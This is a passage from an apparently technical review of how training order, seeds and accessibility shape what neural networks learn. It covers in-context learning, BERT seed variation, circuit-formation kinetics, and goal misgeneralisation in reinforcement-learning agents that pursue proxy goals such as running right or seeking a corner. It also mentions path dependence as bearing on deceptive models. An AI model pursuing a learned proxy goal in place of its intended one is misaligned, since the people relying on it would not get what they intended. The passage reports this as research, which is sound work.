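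In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) explain why the temporary strategy appears at all. They found that a two-layer transformer's final strategy was a hybrid. The network used its memory to choose among the labels that appeared in the context, and it no longer mattered which character each label accompanied.

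The two strategies shared most of the second layer, which stayed almost the same when the network changed from one to the other, while the first layer took on a different role. The researchers confirmed this by inserting second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. This hardly changed the behaviour of versions from after the initial plateau.

They identify three conditions for the temporary strategy to appear. It has to reduce the loss, it has to lie close to the path towards the final strategy, and the final strategy has to develop slowly enough for the temporary one to appear first. They also trained a network on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy, then switched to data that also allowed in-context learning. In-context learning appeared and faded as before if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late.

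This is close to Ostwald's idea that a substance passes first to the "nearest" state. It also shows a weakness in measuring accessibility by training separate networks on tasks where only one strategy works. The network had trouble learning in-context learning when no other strategy could solve the task. It learned much faster when the other strategy was also available, because progress towards that strategy built parts that both could use. Training separate networks would have made in-context learning seem hard to reach, although it was the first strategy to dominate when both were available.

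Singh and colleagues then used their explanation to make the temporary strategy, in-context learning, last. This strategy required matching two different drawings of the same character, which they thought might put it at a disadvantage, so they made the matching drawing in the context identical to the one to be labelled. In-context learning was then faster to learn and no worse at the task, and it persisted. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer.

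Neither study tested a large language model. Natural language has many rare words, and the 2023 experiments suggest that this variety slows the decline, which may be why nobody had reported it in such models. The decline would not show in the training loss, which kept improving while the ability disappeared. The 2023 study therefore recommends testing for the ability throughout training and, in some cases, stopping while the loss is still falling.

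## Repeating the run and changing the order of training

If the starting parameters or the order of the examples has a lasting effect on what a network learns, training more likely found the solution because it was quick to learn than because it was stable. Researchers can test for this effect by repeating a run with a new seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

Agreement between runs does not prove that stability determined the result, though. If one solution forms much faster than the others, every run will reach it first, and the runs will agree even though speed determined the result.

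### Path dependence and its two measures

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is at its strongest, the circuits a network learns early remove the need for alternatives and survive to the end, so different runs finish with different circuits. When it is at its weakest, later circuits replace earlier ones and every run finishes with similar circuits. Strong path dependence would make it more useful to check a model halfway through training, but two laboratories with slightly different training recipes might then produce models that behave differently. Arguments about deceptive models often depend on how strong path dependence is.

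Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. They suggest measuring how well the half-trained model predicts the final one, and how well one run predicts another with slightly different settings. These are separate measurements, and all four combinations are possible:

| Half-trained model predicts the final one | One run predicts another | Possible explanation |
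|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Early differences between runs persist, because of a tie or a trap |
| No | Yes | A later solution replaces the early ones in every run, as in grokking |
| Yes | Yes | Every run soon finds the same solution, because it forms fastest or is most stable |
| No | No | Networks keep moving between solutions, or change late and at random times |

A reader's comment on the post gave a small example of path dependence. A two-layer network 500 neurons wide was trained to separate two groups of points with exact gradients, so there was no batch noise. The reader penalised large weights for about the first 100 steps and then removed the penalty. The resulting boundary between the groups differed from the one learned without any penalty, and remained different for at least 5,000 steps. If both boundaries separate the training points, little gradient is left to move the network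 from one to the other, so the two solutions may well be tied on training loss.

Another commenter agreed that such nudges work, but would not call this path dependence if ordinary random starts nearly always lead to the same result. A training process could be sensitive to deliberate intervention even if its results don't vary between ordinary runs.

Neel Nanda offered evidence against path dependence from his work on induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the last time the current word appeared and copying what followed it. He and his colleagues had found that induction heads form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes, although the timing seemed very sensitive to how a model encodes word positions. Robert Kirk suggested that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not, and Hubinger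 agreed. Another commenter guessed that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours.

Training runs can also learn the same features but encode them differently. As its title indicates, the 2025 talk *Same features, different encodings* reported this in a comparison of networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily on three simple tasks, including modular addition.

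### Equal scores and different strategies

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much behaviour can vary among models with similar scores. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times. In each run, they started from the same pretrained parameters and briefly trained the model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the model.

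On new examples similar to the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The low-scoring models nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second, as if shared words were enough.

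Some of the variation between seeds is measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. The choice of test questions can therefore explain differences of about a point, but not a range from 0% to 66%.

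Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of McCoy's models and measured the loss along a straight line from one model's parameters to the other's. The loss rose and then fell between a model that relied on shared words and one that generalised better. There was usually no barrier of this kind between two models with similar strategies. Grouping the models by the size of these barriers produced two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged about 10% on the misleading pairs, compared with 30% in the larger one.

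They also fine-tuned 100 models to recognise duplicate questions and tracked the models during training. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models near its centre became more entrenched there. A check early in training might therefore predict which strategy a model will eventually use.

### Why variation does not show a trap

Different seeds can also produce different solutions when those solutions score equally well, and longer training need not reduce this variation. McCoy and colleagues explain their result this way, suggesting that the loss has many equally attractive minima. To show that training gets trapped in a worse solution, researchers would also need to find one that scores strictly better but that training fails to reach.

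It is unclear which of the two the BERT clusters represent. In the sentence task, the smaller cluster averaged 83.9% on ordinary new examples and the larger one 84.4%, so the strategies may not be exactly tied. But these accuracies don't show whether either cluster is a trap, because that depends on the training objective. The barriers are also uncertain, since they were measured along a straight line, which is rarely the easiest route. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the clusters, although training can still have trouble following such a path if it is narrow. Comparing the full training loss of the two clusters, and then training both for much longer, would help settle the question.

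The clusters also depend on how the model is trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, relied less on shared words and showed no clear clusters. BERT's strong clustering disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier on its own before adjusting the rest of the model.

### Fifty pretraining runs

All the BERT runs shared one pretrained model, so they could not show how much pretraining varies. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had a different seed, which changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. Overall accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size and with sudden spikes in the loss.

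Their measures of agreement come close to answering Hebbar and Hubinger's two questions. They compared sets of multiple-choice answers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they match completely. Agreement between seeds reached about 0.5 after 10,000 of the 143,000 steps and stayed there. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Each run's agreement with its own final version kept rising until the end, so a late checkpoint predicted the final model's answers well, but a second run predicted them only moderately well.

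This fits the first row of the table above, but it doesn't show that the runs found different solutions. Small models guess at many of these questions, and different guesses would also lower kappa. Agreement on answers also didn't make it possible to predict a run's overall quality early. The parameters of the two outlying runs looked unusual long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of data to predict final accuracy reliably.

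*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds at each of the same sizes to study when particular abilities appear. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared suddenly, at different times for different seeds, and generally earlier in larger models. All models with 160 million or 410 million parameters acquired it, but some smaller ones never did.

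Attention patterns were the bottleneck. The researchers recovered most of the missing performance by copying the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had an ability into the previous checkpoint. The results qualify Nanda's point about induction heads. These heads may form at a similar stage on average, but the timing in a particular run depends on the seed.

### Critical learning periods

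Changing the order of training allows a more controlled test, because researchers can decide which data a network trains on first. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on in-context learning, for example, a temporary strategy appeared if the data changed early in training but never if they changed late.

The idea that early experience can have permanent effects comes from biology. A kitten that has one eye covered during its first months can permanently lose much of the sight in that eye, while an adult cat is largely unaffected. In 2017 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto described a similar critical learning period in image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on blurred images first and switched to sharp ones later. If the switch came too late, further training did not restore full accuracy.

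Later work found related effects. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams reported that networks trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it generalised worse than those trained on all of it from the start. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

### A rate law for forming circuits

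In *The Kinetics of Training*, published in July 2026, Lei Dong tries to describe both the timing of new abilities and the loss of plasticity with one equation. The experiments cover two families of transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters, as well as smaller networks trained on artificial tasks. The equation applies to circuits whose last few parts are useless until all of them are in place:

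rate of formation = N × ν × σ(c) × exp(−βK) − D

N is the number of sites, meaning attention heads still free to take on a new role, and ν is how often training tries a new arrangement. The drive σ(c) depends on c, the share of relevant examples in the data, and is zero below a minimum share. K is the number of parts that must form together, and β sets how much harder each part makes this. D is the rate at which training breaks up what has formed.

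In an artificial task where partial solutions gave no benefit, the time a circuit took to form depended on how many parts were missing, not on its size. Circuits with three, four and five parts, each missing three, took about 4,600, 6,200 and 5,400 steps to form. Each additional part that had to be learned together with the others multiplied the wait by at least 11. The barrier is much lower in real language models, where Dong estimates β at about 0.23, so another part multiplies the wait by only about 1.3. The proposed reason is that many parts of a real circuit are useful on their own, so training builds them separately and leaves only a few to be learned together.

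When Dong repeated an easy artificial task with 60 seeds, the waiting times before success were almost identical. On hard tasks, they were close to an exponential distribution, in which the chance of success at the next step stays the same however long the run has gone without success. If the average wait were 50,000 steps, about 6% of runs would reach step 143,000 without the circuit. Seeds could then differ at the end of training, as in Baherwani's smaller models, even though all of them would eventually form the same circuit.

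Dong presents the work as a counterexample to the claim that this timing is random. An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous word, and it appears after about 1.24 times as many training steps as that head. This ratio predicted when induction heads would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. But the two claims are compatible, because the seed could determine when the earlier head appears, which is about 80% of the way to the step at which the induction head appears.

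### When a shortcut forms first

One of Dong's artificial tasks has two competing solutions. Some numbers in a sequence are the sum of the previous K numbers (modulo 64), and the network has to predict them. It can do this by adding the K numbers. If the previous number was also a sum, the network can instead take a shortcut by doubling that number and subtracting the one K + 1 places before the number being predicted. With K = 2, for example, the sequence 3, 5, 8 continues with 5 + 8 = 13, and 2 × 8 − 3 also gives 13. The shortcut uses only two numbers, however large K is.

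With K = 2, the networks learned the true sum in about 300 steps. From K = 3 to K = 6, they learned the shortcut, and the time they needed stopped rising with K. Dong compares this to kinetic control because the networks learned the solution with the lower barrier instead of the more accurate one.

The shortcut fails whenever a sum follows an ordinary number, so the true sum should also score better in training. This makes the result a better candidate for a trap than the BERT clusters. But Dong measured when each solution formed, and only longer training could show whether the true sum eventually replaces the shortcut.

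Results from the same task are evidence against a literal version of Ostwald's rule. Dong first suspected that networks learn partial sums before the full sum, but found no such stage in any of eight runs.

### A deadline for learning

To study the effect of order, Dong withheld an ability and introduced it late. The models, with 70 million parameters, trained first on plain text and then on a mixture in which about half the material was repeated passages, which reward an induction head. The longer they had trained on plain text, the longer they took to learn:

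| Steps on plain text first | Further steps before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Did not appear within 4,400 |

The deadline was at about 3,200 steps. It was later for larger models, beyond 6,000 steps at 160 million parameters and beyond 8,000 at 410 million. Loss on held-out text fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 during the wait, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

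Dong attributes the deadline to a shortage of free heads. During the wait, the heads' attention patterns became more concentrated, as if they had become specialized for the plain text. To test this, Dong reset different weights in six models that had passed the deadline. A head's query and key weights determine which earlier words it attends to, while its value and output weights determine what information it passes on.

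| Weights reset to random values | Models that then learned the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

The reset did not change the data, so the data cannot have prevented the models from learning. Together with the delays, this is strong evidence that the order of training alone can determine what a model learns. Models that received the same final mixture ended with or without the ability depending on their earlier training. The ability should lower the loss on the repeated passages, so the models that missed the deadline were probably trapped in a worse solution.

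But the word "deadline" may be too strong. By Dong's own account, a network shows no progress before it suddenly succeeds, so 4,400 flat steps are not enough to tell a permanent failure from a long wait. Models past the deadline could also still learn the ability once repeated passages made up a little over 70% of the data, so they had become unable to learn it from the original mixture but not from a richer one.

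A proof in a simplified attention model supports the mechanism by showing that heads committed to other tasks can make a new ability practically unlearnable without any visible sign in the loss. The proof assumes that the network always identifies the task correctly. This makes it easier to attribute the failure to learn to a shortage of heads, but it also makes the model less like real transformers. Dong had predicted that free heads would disappear at a constant rate, but withdrew this prediction when the rate fell about fifteenfold during the experiment.

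The deadlines, measured in training steps, probably do not apply to commercial pretraining, because these runs processed far less text per step. Ordinary text also exposes a model to repetition from the start of training, so it would rarely have to learn this ability late.

### Whether gradient noise can free a network

Dong tested whether batch noise, learning rate, batch size, weight decay or dropout (switching off random neurons during training) acts as a temperature that developers could raise to free a trapped network. None did, and neither did combinations of them. To act as a temperature, noise must be equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Gradient noise, for example, differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had formed a circuit and networks that had not yet formed one. A higher learning rate sped up training without making the barrier easier to cross.

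Random noise added equally to every weight does qualify. In Dong's artificial tasks, a small amount of this noise cut the time before a hard circuit formed by 23–41%, but delayed an easy one. We would expect this if noise helps networks cross barriers, since the easy circuit had almost no barrier.

The learning-rate result conflicts with Ersoy and Wiesner's experiments on small linear networks, where escape times changed with the learning rate as Kramers's formula predicts. Differences in the networks or the kind of barrier may explain this. Noise can also carry a network over a barrier without meeting Dong's definition, as the escape formulas for uneven gradient noise allow. Failing the test therefore rules out thermal equilibrium, but noise could still have carried the network over a barrier.

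## Applying the tests to the goals of reinforcement learning agents

Most of the experiments on features, grokking and training order used networks that label images or continue sequences. To test goals, researchers need an agent and a situation in which two goals that agreed during training call for different actions. They can then check whether the goal the agent didn't learn would have scored better in training, and whether the goal it did learn lasts.

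### Why the coin game is a tie

An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them by chance, so a fair test of the coin game has to account for luck. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have collected slightly more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

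Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the estimates of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, were highest beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin: moving right in the agent's behavior, and being near the wall in the critic's estimates.

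The reward cannot explain why an agent would learn either goal, because both earn the same reward as pursuing the coin on every training level. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralisation doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, only that both are possible. They also designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

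Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels, so that reaching the end of the level and getting the coin no longer always coincided. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied coin positions prevented the failure.

This result is informative because the incentive was so small. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in about 55% of the random levels, it loses 45% of the reward on 2% of levels, or 0.9% of the total. That difference was enough to shift behaviour towards the coin in most training runs, so training must not get stuck easily on running right in this game. But these agents trained on the random levels from the start. A harder test would first train an agent to run right and only then add the 2% of random levels.

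### Early attempts to predict the winner

In an online discussion of these experiments, two participants tried to use parameter counting to predict which goal the agent would learn. They argued that it would learn "go to the end of the level" rather than "find the coin" because the first goal takes fewer parameters to encode, which leaves more of them free to vary.

This applies the volume explanation of simplicity bias to goals. A reader replied that kinetics might be a better guide than energetics, since the order in which a network learns things seems to matter. They also suggested working out which heuristics receive the largest gradients when training starts from small random parameters. Nobody in the discussion ran an experiment to decide between the two ideas.

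Parameter counting is hard to apply when neither goal is obviously simpler. In one of Langosco's mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. There is no general reason why recognising yellow should take fewer parameters than recognising a diagonal line.

In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because they gave it more frequent feedback, which is an explanation based on speed of learning.

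### When the agent's own behaviour changes the data

Some of Shah's examples are not clear ties. In one grid world, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but they destroy monsters on contact. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes.

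The agent's behaviour fell between the two goals. It did not collect shields as if they were all that mattered, but it valued them too highly once they were useless. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, almost completely removed this excess. As in the coin game, training no longer produced the easier goal once the data penalised it.

Another agent, which learned continuously rather than in separate episodes, earned reward by chopping trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was good enough to clear most of its environments of trees, it spent a long time earning almost nothing before it learned to leave enough of them standing.

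A better policy therefore replaced the early one. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover. Supervised experiments cannot show this kind of trap. The obstacle was in the environment rather than the loss landscape, because with no trees left, the agent could not get the experience it needed to learn restraint.

### A mouse that learns in stages

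Elliott and colleagues studied a case where one goal scores strictly better than another, and tracked an agent as its goal changed from one to the other. The agent is a mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid that earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese. Each step after the first multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.98 a ten-step route earns 0.98⁹, or about 0.83.

In a fraction α of the training levels, the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. This setting comes from earlier work on minimax-regret training, a method of choosing training levels. If α is 0, corner-seeking and cheese-seeking earn the same reward in training, and the mouse learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. If α is 1, nothing favours the corner. For values in between, cheese-seeking earns more than corner-seeking, but only on some levels.

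There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly at each point in training. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mouse typically went through three policies. The table gives the average local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of complexity, over 25 runs:

| Policy | What the mouse does | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
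| Corner-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed almost level during each stage. Between stages, regret fell quickly and the LLC jumped. A developer who stopped the run shown in the paper at step 2,000 would have had a mouse that sought the corner.

A worse solution appears first, lasts for a while and then gives way to a better one, which resembles Ostwald's rule. Elliott and colleagues explain this sequence with their free-energy formula, without barriers. With little experience, "up or left" has the lowest free energy, and the more complex policies take over as the number of episodes grows. On this account, the policy would be at equilibrium throughout, and the equilibrium would shift as the mouse gained experience.

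They contrast this with the common assumption that an agent falls short of the best policy because the optimiser is flawed or lacks computing power. In goal misgeneralisation, they think the reason is arguably the simplicity of the worse policy.

### Whether the stages reflect speed or stability

The equilibrium account can explain why some runs skipped corner-seeking. Corner-seeking has the lowest free energy at some point only if moving to it from "up or left" reduces regret by more, per unit of added LLC, than moving from it to cheese-seeking does. When γ is close to 1, delay barely reduces the return, so a direct route to the corner is only slightly better than a wandering one. When α is large, moving to cheese-seeking reduces regret by more. In the experiments, runs with γ = 0.99 and α of 0.6 or 0.7 always went straight from "up or left" to cheese-seeking.

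A difference in speed could produce the same pattern. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of training steps before corner-seeking appeared was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.6, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 lengthens the wait from about 740 steps to about 990. If corner-seeking takes long enough to form, cheese-seeking may form first.

The effect of α in this formula is harder to reconcile with equilibrium. Elliott and colleagues point out that a larger α gives the mouse more reason to leave "up or left". Other things being equal, their theory would then predict an earlier change, but in the fitted formula the change comes later, by about 140 steps when α rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Something besides the balance of regret and complexity seems to affect the timing.

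Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent as an open problem, and the order of the stages fits either account.

### Removing a few training levels

A follow-up study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), came closer to separating speed from stability. It measured how each part of the mouse's network responds to changes in the training levels. A susceptibility is the rate at which the complexity of one part, such as a single layer, changes as a given starting arrangement becomes slightly more common. A large value suggests that the part matters for handling that arrangement.

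During the "up or left" stage, the mouse ignores where everything is. Most of the network's complexity is in its last layers, with little in the layers that process the picture. Yet the susceptibilities already separate arrangements where the mouse can reach the cheese with this policy from most of those where it cannot.

A few arrangements stood out among those where a mouse that only moves up or left cannot reach the cheese. In these, the mouse starts on the left wall with the cheese just to the right of the top-left corner, or on the top row with the cheese just below that corner. The mouse ends up in the corner, one square from the cheese. Presumably a single stray step then earns the reward, which makes these levels an easy place to start learning to leave the corner.

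To test whether these arrangements mattered, the researchers removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirrored arrangements around the opposite corner in other runs. Each group had at least 100 runs:

| Training levels | Cheese-seeking by step 5,000 | Cheese-seeking by the end (step 16,270) |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements | 35% | 91% |
| Mirrored arrangements removed | 37% | 89% |
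| Arrangements near the top-left corner removed | 18% | 67% |

This is the strongest evidence in the mouse experiments for selection by speed. The researchers removed only about 20 of the 14,520 arrangements, so they can hardly have changed how much better cheese-seeking scores. When they removed a similar number as a control, there was no clear effect. The levels near the corner seem to have worked like a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without changing which product is more stable.

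At the end of training, a third of the runs without these levels had not reached the higher-scoring policy, although it was available. That fits the definition of a trap, but the share of runs that had reached this policy had risen well above its level at step 5,000, so many of the remaining runs might also have reached it with more training.

The times in the table also provide a rough check on the equilibrium formula. A corner-seeking mouse never moves down or right, so it fails on about 71% of the levels with randomly placed cheese. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, its regret is therefore about 0.37 higher than a cheese-seeking mouse's. The average LLCs differ by 203, so the formula gives a critical number of about 4,600 episodes. But most of the ordinary runs needed more than 5,000 training steps, and each step used a whole batch of episodes.

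Taken literally, these figures mean that the mouse kept seeking the corner long after cheese-seeking had become the favoured solution, as a metastable crystal survives when a more stable form exists. But the calculation assumes a particular temperature. If the noise in training corresponds to a higher one, cheese-seeking would have become favoured later.

### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

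The mouse's network kept changing after the mouse had learned to seek cheese reliably. In ten runs with α = 0.6, the LLC fell almost without interruption while behaviour stayed nearly the same. The spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven on average. Early in this last stage, the network seemed to work differently on levels that corner-seeking had already solved than on the others, and this difference gradually faded.

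This resembles the drift along a valley in grokking experiments, where a network that already fits its data moves towards a simpler solution. It supports the equilibrium account, but only for movement among networks that behave alike. Such movement can simplify an agent's internal structure without changing its goal.

The follow-up also tested whether an earlier goal has a lasting effect on the agent. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, some runs passed through corner-seeking and others skipped it. Elliott and colleagues detected a difference between the two groups' susceptibilities at the end of training. But the runs that skipped corner-seeking had also spent longer as cheese-seekers. When the researchers compared all the runs 6,000 steps after they became cheese-seekers, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference at the end of training therefore came from how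 much time each run had to lose traces of its earlier goal.

Another measurement complicates this. The researchers altered the network's internal activity to push the mouse away from the cheese, and found that some directions of travel were harder to disrupt than others. These differences did not shrink along with the susceptibilities. In the runs with α = 0.5 they grew, and they were larger in runs that had skipped the corner-seeking stage. If the differences were left over from that stage, they should have been smaller in those runs.

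With α = 1, no direction is special in the training levels, but 79% of the 101 networks singled out one or two of the four main directions. Each direction was singled out in roughly 20–30% of runs, and the choice depended more on the random starting parameters than on random events during training. This is a tie between equivalent internal arrangements, like the one between mirror-image molecules. A small bias in the data was enough to break the tie. When 20% of the levels started the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction became the only special one in 60 of 100 runs, compared with around 15% without the bias.

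### Training on one goal and then another

The mouse was trained in one environment throughout. Developers often train a model on several tasks in turn, so a goal learned early might affect what the model learns from a later reward. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that search small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape.

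The main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve were trained first, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Copies of each were then trained on each of eight second goals, which produced the other 96. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The agents in the main analysis had seen only one object at a time during training, so they had never needed to choose consistently between objects.

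The choices were still consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using the Elo method that ranks chess players, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers 190 other agents, most of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. We can therefore summarise an agent's behaviour in new situations by how much it values each object.

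Shape generally influenced these values more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but another agent in the same study, trained on a red diamond, preferred red objects. Langosco's agent, which had a different maze and network, also chose colour over shape. Which features are accessible depends on the particular objects and network, and a rule such as "shape before colour" would have failed for the last two agents.

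Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red highly but crosses only weakly. Reversing the order could change the final values considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

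### A model of how the values form

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, from which it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the model gives the probability of reaching it as

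p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The model then simulates training by adjusting the hidden numbers to increase

p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of success. The second rewards uncertainty, which keeps the simulated agents from becoming perfect. Its strength, τ, is 0.698 in the version fitted to all the agents. The slope of this objective is proportional to (1 − τv)p(1 − p), so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, or 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

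How much each feature gains along the way depends on a table of similarities, which the researchers fitted to the agents' choices. A feature's similarity to itself works like its learning rate. If a stage runs until learning stops, a feature's value changes by

(1.43 − v) × (feature's similarity to the goal) / (goal's similarity to itself)

where similarity to the goal is the sum of the similarities to its colour and its shape.

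When an untrained agent starts learning to reach a red cross, the model gives red a value of −1.11 and cross a value of −0.27, so the goal's value is −1.38 and has to rise by 2.82. Red has a similarity of 4.52 to itself, cross has 8.88, and the similarity between them is −0.41. The similarity to the goal is therefore 4.10 for red and 8.47 for cross, and the goal's similarity to itself is their sum, 12.57. Each feature gains in proportion to its similarity to the goal, so red gains 2.82 × 4.10/12.57 = 0.92 and cross gains 2.82 × 8.47/12.57 = 1.90. Shape receives about two thirds of the learning, although colour and shape identified the goal equally well.

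The same rule, applied once for each stage, gives the effect of order:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.67 when the agent first encounters the red cross. The new goal then has to gain only 1.48 instead of 2.82, and learning stops before the cross shape gains much value. This is close to gradient starvation, where learning one feature leaves little gradient for another. The diamond keeps most of its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. When two goals share no feature, their similarity is usually small, so training on one barely affects the other and the order matters little.

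### What sequential training shows about speed and stability

In the model, every combination of hidden numbers that gives the goal a value of 1.43 scores equally well. These combinations form a flat surface. Training moves the agent in a straight line to the nearest point on that surface, and nothing then moves it along the surface. Accessibility therefore breaks the tie exactly, because the starting point determines which of the equally good solutions the agent learns. That solution could fairly be described as Ostwald's "nearest" state.

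It is less certain that real agents work this way. Brown and Young estimated the learning rates from the agents' final choices, not from how quickly separate agents learned each feature, so the model may describe the outcome in terms of speed even if speed didn't cause it. However, the model passed a demanding test by predicting the choices of agents with two stages of training better than any alternative they tried, even when they had fitted it only to agents with one stage.

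One of those alternatives ignored the order of training and treated both goals as if the agent had learned them together. When fitted to all 298 agents, it had an average error (a measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices) of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model, 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal, and 0.368 for random guessing. The goals an agent had trained on mattered a great deal, but their order explained only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the same training.

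The persistence of first-stage goals is not evidence of a trap. In the second stage of the main experiment, the maze contained only the new goal, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value blue diamonds. Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken old values, as grokking might suggest, but they did not test this. A longer second stage with a blue diamond in every maze would be a better test, because each step of a detour towards the diamond would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1.

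## Applying the tests to language models

A language model already has many dispositions when a new round of fine-tuning starts. In pretraining it learned to continue the words of doctors, swindlers, teachers and film villains, and earlier fine-tuning has usually taught it to answer as a helpful assistant. Because new training can strengthen one of these dispositions instead of building something else, the accessible solutions are mostly those near what the model already does.

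A solution can be near because it needs only a small change in the parameters, because it changes the model's answers only slightly, or because the model already behaves that way now and then. Researchers usually measure the change in answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

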